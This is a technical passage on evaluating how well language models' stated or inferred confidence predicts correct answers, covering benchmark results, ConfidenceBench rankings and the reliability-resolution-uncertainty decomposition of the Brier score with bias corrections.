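Testers cannot get token probabilities from many commercial models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

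### Repeated samples and internal states

If a model answers the same question ten times and writes "1884" in seven of the replies, its agreement score for 1884 is 0.7. The tester needs a program that recognizes "1884" and "in March 1884" as the same answer. Ghosh and colleagues found agreement scores more informative than verbal confidence or classifiers, though they required about ten times the usual computation. The method fails when a model has learned something false, because all ten replies may then give the same wrong year.

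A classifier uses the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 numbers in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B at the end of each answer, rescaled them as z, and fitted a weight for each, w, and a constant, b:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

They fitted these to about 75,000 graded answers. Running the model took six hours on one graphics processor, and training the classifier took less than two minutes. Its AUROC was 0.88 on questions like those in training and 0.83 on six unfamiliar datasets. (Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consultancy that funded the study.)

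Such a classifier may learn only which kinds of question are hard. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, a program given only the words of the question did at least as well as the classifier did at the earliest layer where it worked. A forecast based on the type of question can still be useful, as climatology is, but it is the tester's forecast about the model and doesn't show that the model can recognize its own mistakes.

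### Three ways of asking the same thing

Verbal confidence and agreement among samples both work without special access to the model, but verbal confidence takes far less computation because it adds only a few words to each reply. Verbal confidence would be most useful if different ways of asking for it gave similar results. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used one prompt to ask for a number from 0 to 100 and another to ask for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". A third prompt let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

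The researchers pre-registered the test, setting the pass mark in advance at a rank correlation of at least 0.60 for each pair of formats. A correlation of 1 means that both formats put the answers in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer or pass, and 0.25 between labels and that choice.

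The numbers had little room to vary, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher. In 26.8% of those cases, about 3,500, the same model passed when a wrong answer would cost it points. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

so answering pays whenever p is above two thirds. At 90% it is worth 0.7 points on average, and passing is worth nothing. A model that acted on its stated 90% would never pass. The stated number, the decision to pass or both must therefore be a poor guide to the model's chance of being right.

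The third format allows only two replies, which limits how high its correlations can go but cannot explain a negative one. A more serious limitation is that all five models are small and belong to one family. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that verbal confidence was fairly stable when they changed the scale or vocabulary of the request, but less stable when they added phrases for the model to choose from. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had more trouble, and all the Qwen2.5 models in the pre-registered test are in that range.

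The wording of an answer can affect a model's confidence as much as the wording of the request. When Kim and Kang gave their models answers to rate, confidence on TriviaQA was 11 percentage points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form. Across all four datasets, confidence was only about 6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

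### How few values models use

Models use very few of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. Alves and Vermeersch found only 8 different values among the stated scores for 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B. When they had the same model judge its answers in a separate step, it used 13.

Larger models do only slightly better. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each used between 15 and 28 different values. The three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95 and was right on 85% of those questions.

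If a model gives two answers the same confidence, no later analysis of that number can distinguish them. Suppose half of the answers to which GPT-5.2 gave 95% confidence had a 99% chance of being right and the other half had a 71% chance, for an average of 85%. Recalibration could replace every 95 with 85, for an expected Brier score of 0.1275 on these answers. Giving each half its own probability would improve the expected score to 0.1079.

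Coarse scores also limit the choice of cut-off for anyone who wants to accept only the safest answers. A score with 8 possible values allows at most 8 cut-offs and at most 8 points on a calibration curve. For Gemma 2 2B, Alves and Vermeersch found no cut-off at which 90% of the accepted answers were correct.

A confidence scale with fewer steps can work better. Dai and Wang compared scales using a ratio that measures how well a model's confidence separates its right and wrong answers, relative to its ability at the task. All seven models in this comparison did slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse, and one from 60 to 100 was even worse for most models because they chose numbers near the top.

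Testers with access to token probabilities can also record the probability that the model gives to every possible reply from 0% to 100%, instead of only the reply it writes, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did. The average of these replies, weighted by their probabilities, can take almost any value in that range, so two answers that would both get "95%" may still have different averages.

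### Frontier models on ConfidenceBench

Much of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones most people use. ConfidenceBench covers 15 commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. Its 200 questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times, while a volunteer answered each once, with internet access and a one-minute limit per question.

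| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
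| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last by a wide margin. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80 and 100%, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 were spread over the whole range.

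The best scores show that verbal confidence from a large model can be informative, but the mix of questions may make this test easier than it looks. A model would score 0.114, ahead of all but two of those tested, if it identified the unknowable questions, guessed at random on them with 25% confidence, and answered 90% of the rest correctly with 90% confidence on each. It would need only those two confidence values. Ordinary factual questions seldom divide so neatly into two groups. On Dai and Wang's three datasets, which cover general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. The prompts also differed, and ConfidenceBench used only one wording, so its results don't show how stable the ranking is across wordings.

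### Asking about effort and ability

Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model about. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave 12 models questions from 38 tasks. After each answer, the model gave ratings from 1 to 10 for effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals and, last, confidence. The prompt did not define any of these words.

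For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted errors better than ratings of confidence did, with high effort treated as a sign of a wrong answer. The best rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence on average. Some of this advantage is probably luck, because the best of several ratings was chosen after the results were known.

The benefit for factual questions is less clear. Effort was most useful on tasks that need reasoning. On tasks that mainly involve recalling facts, ability and confidence were the best predictors more often than effort. This is a reason for someone testing factual answers to add a question about ability, but not to drop the one about confidence. The tester would first have to convert ability ratings into probabilities too, by using graded answers to measure how often the model is correct when it rates its ability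 7 out of 10, for example.

### Rules for a test

Before seeing any scores, the tester should decide how to word the request, how to read a number from the reply, and how to treat replies that contain none. ConfidenceBench counted replies without a number as random guesses with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. If the wording needs tuning, the tester should do it on separate questions, because the best result from ten prompts tried on the test itself is partly due to luck.

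Even a wording chosen in advance can be unusual, so it is worth testing several and reporting the score for each. For example, the prompts could ask for a number from 0 to 100, a number from 0 to 20, or a phrase from a list with stated ranges. If the wording changes which of two models scores higher, the test has not established which is better. Kim and Kang ask researchers who use token probabilities to report the full prompt and how they combined the tokens.

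Dai and Wang advise looking at the distribution of stated values before interpreting any calibration score. Testers should also publish it as a table with the number of right and wrong answers at each value, which takes 8 rows for a model that uses 8 values. This table gives the joint distribution that Murphy and Winkler recommended, and readers can use it to recalculate the Brier score, try different bins for the ECE, or see whether a model gave nearly the same number every time.

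## Splitting the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A tester can split the Brier score into three terms using a table of every probability a model stated, with the number of right and wrong answers at each. The reliability term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies of right answers. The resolution term measures how far those frequencies are from the overall frequency of right answers, or base rate, and the uncertainty term depends only on the base rate. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) introduced this version of the split, which is now standard in forecast verification.

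### The derivation

Group the answers by stated probability, and number the groups with k. Four symbols are enough:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pₖ | The probability that the model stated for group k (c in the earlier formulas) |
| wₖ | The share of all answers that are in group k |
| qₖ | The share of the answers in group k that are correct |
| ō | The base rate, or the share of all answers that are correct, which equals Σ wₖqₖ |

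Within a group, a share qₖ of the answers is correct, and each of these has a squared error of (1 − pₖ)². The rest are wrong, and each has a squared error of pₖ². The Brier score is therefore

Brier = Σ wₖ [qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ²]

The expression in brackets multiplies out to pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ. Adding and subtracting qₖ² turns it into

(pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ²) + (qₖ − qₖ²) = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

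The proof that the Brier score is proper used the same step, with the forecaster's belief in place of the observed frequency. Summing over the groups gives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)

Sanders published this two-part version in 1963, according to Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*. The first sum is already the reliability term. The other sum is the score that the model would get by stating the observed frequency in every group, and it still mixes how hard the questions were with how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. To separate these, take the variance of the frequencies around the base rate:

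Σ wₖ(qₖ − ō)² = Σ wₖqₖ² − ō²

Because Σ wₖqₖ equals ō, it follows that

Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = ō − Σ wₖqₖ² = ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ō)²

Putting this back into the two-part version gives Murphy's result:

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)
= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The resolution term has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers, and so improves, the score. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, and the two are equal only if the answers in each group are all right or all wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes resolution as the variance of the recalibrated probabilities, which is what the formula calculates once each stated probability is replaced by its observed frequency.

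For rain forecasts, the uncertainty term does not depend on forecast quality, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert stress. But when a language model states confidence in its own answers, the term depends on the model's accuracy.

### Two models with 60 correct answers each

The split explains why models A and B in the earlier example had Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.15, even though each got 70 of 100 questions right and had an ECE of 0. Both had a reliability term of 0 and an uncertainty term of 0.21. Model A had a resolution of 0, while model B had a resolution of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which accounts for the whole difference.

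That model B was perfectly calibrated, which is rare. In a more realistic version, each model gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B is overconfident:

| | Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Model B, group 1 | 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Model B, group 2 | 50% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Each of model B's groups contains half of its answers, so each has a weight of 0.5:

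reliability = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.02125
resolution = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.60)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.09
uncertainty = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24
Brier = 0.02125 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.17125

Scoring the answers one at a time gives the same result. The 45 correct answers at 95% have a squared error of 0.0025 each, and the 5 wrong ones have 0.9025 each. The 50 answers at 50% have 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 17.125, or 0.17125 per answer.

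For model A, the reliability and resolution terms are both 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.24. Its ECE is also 0, while model B's is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125. Anyone choosing the model with the lower ECE would therefore choose model A, which gives its users no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. With model B, a user who relied only on the answers given with 95% confidence would be right nine times out of ten.

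*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same reason for reporting AUROC alongside ECE. Model B also has the better AUROC, 0.81 compared with 0.5 for model A.

Hebling Vieira also describes a split that starts from the outcomes, as Murphy and Winkler's likelihood-base rate factorization does. It uses a model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones, which are 84% and 56% for model B. This split is more useful for finding out how confidently a model states its errors, but it doesn't separate the part of the score that recalibration can fix.

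### Reading a reliability diagram

Forecasters usually show these quantities in a reliability diagram. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* explains that the horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis shows how often the event happened. Each point represents a group of forecasts. If the stated probabilities match the frequencies, the points lie on the diagonal. For a language model, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence, because fewer answers were correct than the model's confidence implied.

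A horizontal line at the base rate also shows resolution. Model B has one point at 95% across and 90% up, and another at 50% across and 30% up. These points are 5 and 20 percentage points below the diagonal, and the average of the squared distances, weighted by group size, is the reliability term. Each point is also 30 percentage points from the horizontal line at 60%, and the same weighted average of these squared distances is the resolution term. Model A has a single point, where the diagonal and the horizontal line cross.

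The uncertainty term depends on the height of the horizontal line, but it is not itself a distance. It is largest, at 0.25, when the line is at 50%.

A group of answers improves the score over always stating the base rate if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line, as both of model B's points are. The diagram should also show the number of answers at each point, because a point far from the diagonal matters little if it represents 3 answers out of 1,000.

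Moving a point sideways changes its distance from the diagonal but not its height. Resolution therefore depends only on how the stated probabilities group the answers, not on their values. According to the verification guide hosted by CAWCR, a forecasting system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong. Suppose model B swapped its two probabilities, stating 50% for the answers that are right 90% of the time and 95% for those that are right 30% of the time. Its resolution would still be 0.09, but its reliability term would rise to 0.291 and its Brier score to 0.441. The stated probabilities would badly mislead a user who didn't know about the swap, though a user who did could correct them without losing any information.

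### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, so model B's 95% becomes 90% and its 50% becomes 30%. On the diagram, this moves each point horizontally to the diagonal. The reliability term falls to 0, the resolution term stays at 0.09, and the Brier score improves from 0.171 to 0.150.

Model A's only point is already on the diagonal, so recalibration leaves its 60% unchanged. Any other single number would worsen its score.

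Recalibration cannot create resolution, because two answers with the same stated number always get the same new number, so a group can never split. Two groups can merge, however, if they get the same new number, and merging groups 1 and 2 reduces resolution by

w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × (q₁ − q₂)²

For model B this is 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09, which is all of its resolution. A scale with fewer steps can lose resolution in the same way.

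*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that, in general, a forecast calculated from another forecast cannot have more resolution than the original. Of all the forecasts that can be calculated from the original, the recalibrated version has the best expected score. Someone who has only model B's stated confidences therefore cannot expect a Brier score better than 0.150.

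To get a better score, a tester needs other information, such as the subject of each question. Suppose half of model A's questions are about geography, where it is right 80% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 40% of the time. A tester who replaced 60% with 80% for geography and 40% for chemistry would get a resolution of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.20.

In practice the tester has to learn the frequencies from one set of graded answers and apply them to others. Isotonic regression does this by fitting a series of steps that never go down as the stated probability rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two constants, a and b:

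new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·L + b)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the recalibration curve always rises, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Testing recalibration on the same answers used to fit the curve would make it look too effective. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* examines this bias for the terms of the Brier score themselves.

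### The three terms as differences between scores

Murphy's original derivation was long, with repeated quadratic equations and geometrical arguments. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much simpler way to get the same terms. The tester scores three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes: the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Then

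reliability = score of original − score of recalibrated
resolution = score of base rate − score of recalibrated
uncertainty = score of base rate

For model B the three scores are 0.17125, 0.150 and 0.240, which give the same terms as before: 0.02125 for reliability, 0.09 for resolution and 0.24 for uncertainty. The reliability term is therefore how much recalibration would improve the score, and the resolution term is how much the recalibrated forecasts would improve on the base rate. Resolution minus reliability, 0.069 for model B, is how much the forecasts improve on the base rate without recalibration. The Brier skill score is this difference divided by the uncertainty term.

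The earlier scores for Finley's tornado forecasts can be split in the same way. They were 0.0339 as issued, 0.0153 with Köppen's frequencies and 0.0179 for the base rate. Using unrounded scores, subtracting the second from the first gives a reliability term of 0.0186, and subtracting the second from the third gives a resolution term of 0.0025. Stating his forecasts as certainties therefore raised his score about seven times as much as the information in them lowered it. Dividing his resolution by the uncertainty term gives 0.142, which is exactly the measure that Doolittle proposed in the 1880s.

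The same three-way split works for every strictly proper score. DeGroot and Fienberg had shown this for yes-or-no events in 1982, and Bröcker extended it to events with any finite number of outcomes. He starts from the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q. Part of this penalty is unavoidable, because even an honest forecast of q has an expected penalty, which he calls the entropy, e(q). The rest is the divergence, d(p, q), which is never negative and is 0 only when p equals q. Averaged over all the forecasts,

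expected score = average d(p, q) − average d(ō, q) + e(ō)

For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives Murphy's formula again. Another common score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Model B scores 0.519 on it, which is 0.051 for reliability, minus 0.205 for resolution, plus 0.673 for uncertainty. Model A scores 0.673, so model B again does better.

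Bröcker warns that when neither of two forecasts contains all the information in the other, their ranking may depend on the scoring rule. This applies to two language models when each has learned facts the other has not, so a tester should choose the score before seeing the results.

Siegert's method also allows a better reference than the overall base rate. He tested this on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for whole temperature distributions. Resolution was 0.079 K when the reference was the overall distribution of temperatures. For the same forecasts, it fell to 0.043 K when the reference was a forecast based on the previous summer, because that reference already captured some of the warming trend. A report of resolution therefore needs to state the reference.

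### When bins are too wide

The three terms add up exactly only if every answer in a group has the same stated probability. Testers often sort the probabilities into bins instead, as they do for ECE. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that this requires a correction:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C

V is the average variance of the stated probabilities within a bin, and C is the average covariance between those probabilities and the outcomes.

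Putting all of model B's answers into one bin, from 50% to 100%, shows how much information binning can lose. The average confidence in the bin is 72.5% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is still 0.125. But the resolution term is now 0, because there is only one bin, and the three usual terms add up to 0.256 instead of 0.171. Adding V (0.051) and subtracting 2C (0.135) accounts for the difference. Anyone who looked only at the binned terms would conclude that model B's confidence couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

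Stephenson and colleagues found a smaller version of this problem in 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. They suggest including the correction for this excess in resolution, while Siegert's differences include it in reliability, so two researchers can report different values of both terms for the same forecasts.

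Verbal confidence doesn't need bins if the model uses only 8 or 20 different values, because the tester can treat each value as its own group. Token probabilities and classifier scores vary continuously, so they need bins or a fitted curve.

### Resolution in three studies of language models

Three studies from 2026 report these terms for language models. In each, verbal confidence had less resolution than the alternatives, but the reasons for its poor scores differed.

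Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on the same 842 questions: verbal confidence, a classifier on internal states, and agreement among ten samples. They first recalibrated each measure separately for every combination of model and dataset. The models answered 28% of the questions correctly, so always stating 28% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.202.

| Source | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
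|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier on internal states | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ranking by ECE is the reverse of the ranking by Brier score. Agreement among samples has the worst calibration, perhaps because ten samples give coarse and often extreme scores. But its reliability term is only 0.006 higher than verbal confidence's, while its resolution is 0.032 higher. Verbal confidence had a low ECE because its scores stayed near the base rate. In 9 of the 10 combinations of model and dataset, they never went above 50% after recalibration.

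Ghosh and colleagues had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated source and verbal confidence the worst. On their full test data, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the classifier and 0.036 for verbal confidence, and the gap between best and worst was small enough to be due to chance. From ECE alone, they would have concluded that the three sources were about equally good.

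Even the 0.032 for verbal confidence may be too high. Recalibrating each combination separately builds that combination's accuracy into the recalibrated numbers, so even a source with no information about individual questions would show some resolution when easy and hard combinations were pooled. The 842 questions also include mathematics problems and come from only 10 of the study's 30 combinations, and the Qwen2.5 models are all small.

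Alves and Vermeersch measured reliability, resolution and uncertainty for Gemma 2 2B, which got about 81% of 10,705 questions right. They also report the scores after Platt scaling, which they fitted on nine tenths of the answers at a time and applied to the remaining tenth.

| Source | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
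| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Same model judging in a separate step | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verbal confidence given with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always stating the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Before recalibration, the classifier scores no better than the base rate, and verbal confidence scores barely better than the base rate. The classifier's resolution and reliability terms are both large and cancel out, while both terms are close to 0 for verbal confidence. Platt scaling removes nearly all of the classifier's reliability term, which gives it the best score in the table. It barely improves the score for verbal confidence, which had little calibration error to remove and little resolution.

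Part of the classifier's calibration error came from the grading. The training questions had one reference answer each, but the test questions often had several, so the grader accepted more answers in the test than in training. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the test answers against a single reference, the classifier's reliability term fell by about half, to 0.03.

These results provide little evidence about factual recall, because 98.5% of the test questions come from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model reads a passage that contains the answer. Only 164 questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without a passage. On those, the judging step had an AUROC of 0.66 and the classifier 0.62, with too much uncertainty to tell which was better. A model larger than Gemma 2 2B might also judge its own answers better.

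Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, come closer to ordinary factual questions. They studied two models that reason in writing before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers per question. They trained a classifier to predict correctness from each model's internal state just before the answer, using only questions from TriviaQA. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

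| Dataset and accuracy | Source | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Verbal confidence | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Classifier | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Verbal confidence | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Classifier | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Verbal confidence | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
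| | Classifier | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA (7%) | Verbal confidence | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Classifier | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

(In the rows for verbal confidence, the terms add up to as much as 0.017 more than the Brier score. Xi and colleagues attribute such gaps to variation within their ten bins.)

Verbal confidence does poorly here mainly because the model is overconfident. The reliability term for verbal confidence was close to 0 in the two studies of smaller models, but it is 0.480 on SimpleQA because the model was very confident in answers that were nearly all wrong. The classifier does better on both reliability and resolution in every dataset. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the classifier scored all of the NQ-open answers but the model stated a usable confidence for only 72% of them.

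The SimpleQA rows also show why a raw Brier score can mislead. The classifier's score of 0.076 on SimpleQA is the lowest in the table, but it is worse than the 0.061 it would get by always stating the base rate. The questions were so hard that "probably wrong" was nearly always a good forecast, and the classifier had almost no resolution. Its score of 0.177 on NQ-open is much higher but is the better result, because always stating the base rate would score 0.246 there.

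Xi and colleagues also tested whether recalibration carries over to new questions. Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA reduced the ECE of Qwen3-14B's verbal confidence from 0.178 to 0.013 on that dataset, but the average ECE on the other three datasets fell only from 0.542 to 0.274. AUROC stayed almost the same in both cases, as expected. The recalibrated confidences had an average Brier score of 0.236 on the other datasets, still worse than the roughly 0.17 from stating each dataset's base rate. The mapping was fitted to a dataset where the model got 73% of its answers right, and answers given with 95% confidence were correct much less often on the harder datasets. A tester therefore needs graded answers to the kind of questions users will ask.

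Xi and colleagues got better results by training the Qwen model to output the classifier's probabilities in its text, which reduced the average ECE on the other three datasets to 0.113 and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783. This is consistent with Bröcker's result, because the new confidences are not a function of the old ones.

The classifier's resolution came mostly from recognizing which questions the model could answer. When the classifier had to rank right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was only 0.65. Xi and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The classifier gave those answers an average probability of 67% of being correct, and every other source of confidence they tried gave similarly high estimates.

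## Estimating the three terms from a limited number of questions

The examples so far have treated the observed frequency of correct answers in each group as the model's true chance of being right. In a real test, that frequency comes from a limited number of answers and would differ slightly for another set of similar questions. The Brier score is still correct on average, but the reliability and resolution terms are usually too large.

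### Why a calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a model gives 20 answers with 75% confidence, and each really has a 75% chance of being right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but exactly 15 answers will be right only about one time in five. If 13 or 17 are right instead, the observed frequency differs from the stated probability. The reliability term squares these differences, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

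If a group has n answers with a true chance p of being right, the squared gap averages p(1 − p)/n. The reliability term multiplies this by the group's share of the answers, n/N, so n cancels out. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an average reliability term of

(1/N) Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where the sum covers every group that contains at least one answer. For ten stated probabilities spaced evenly from 5% to 95%, the sum is 1.675, which gives:

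| Number of questions | Average reliability term of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0084 |
| 842 | 0.0020 |
| 2,000 | 0.0008 |
| 4,326 | 0.0004 |

ConfidenceBench has 200 questions and SimpleQA has 4,326, so the same model would look about 20 times worse calibrated on the smaller test.

The 842 questions are those on which Ghosh and colleagues compared three sources of confidence. The classifier's reliability term was 0.0022, about what a calibrated model would average. For verbal confidence it was 0.0017. After recalibration, those confidences rarely went above 50%, and if only the lower five groups contained answers, a calibrated model would average 0.0010 and often score 0.0007 higher or lower by chance. Neither value is good evidence of any calibration error. The 0.0081 for agreement among samples is too high to be chance, since the usual variation around 0.0020 is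 only about 0.001. (These calculations assume that the questions are independent.)

Chance matters much less when calibration is poor. Xi and colleagues report reliability terms from 0.05 to 0.61 for the verbal confidence of their two models, on datasets of 1,000 questions each.

### Correcting the terms

Resolution has the same problem. Imagine a model that gets half of 200 questions right and picks one of ten confidence levels at random for each answer. Its confidence contains no information, but the observed frequencies will still differ between the ten groups by chance. With K groups, the average resolution of such a model is

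(K − 1) ō(1 − ō) / N

or 9 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.011 in this case.

Using more groups makes this worse. If every answer has a different stated probability, each group contains one answer and has an observed frequency of 0 or 1. Replacing each stated probability with that frequency gives a perfect Brier score of 0, but only because the tester has copied the outcomes. Siegert warns of overfitting when there are nearly as many groups as forecasts. This overfitting is an extreme form of the bias that *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds when testers recalibrate on the test's own answers.

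Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed a correction, and Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out the formulas. If group k has nₖ answers and an observed frequency of qₖ, then

correction = (1/N) Σ nₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) / (nₖ − 1)
corrected reliability = reliability − correction
corrected resolution = resolution − correction + ō(1 − ō) / (N − 1)
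corrected uncertainty = uncertainty + ō(1 − ō) / (N − 1)

The sum leaves out groups with only one answer. The changes cancel out when the three terms are combined, so the total stays the same.

For the overconfident model B from the previous section, with 100 answers in two groups of 50, the correction is 0.0031. Its reliability term falls from 0.0213 to 0.0182, while its resolution barely changes, from 0.0900 to 0.0894. If model B had answered only 20 questions, with the same proportions right, the correction would be 0.0167. This would lower the reliability term from 0.0213 to 0.0046, so most of the apparent overconfidence could be due to chance.

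Ferro and Fricker's correction reduces the bias, but they prove that no version of the split can be free of it. The correction can also give impossible values, such as a reliability term of −0.0024 for Model A, which stated 60% for every answer and got exactly 60 of 100 right. A tester who averages results over several tests should keep such negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high again.

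A single estimate can still be imprecise after the average bias is corrected. Siegert simulated 100 tests of 250 forecasts each, for which he knew the true terms. Before correction, reliability and resolution were both too high by about 0.003 on average. After correction, the averages were too low by 0.001 for reliability and 0.0003 for resolution, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the reliability estimate from a single test was typically off by about 0.012 in either direction, four times the original bias.

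He then applied the method to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the maximum temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal norm. The correction reduced the reliability term from 0.00091 to 0.00041, with a standard error of about 0.00045. Even about 3,650 forecasts were too few to show whether there was any calibration error.

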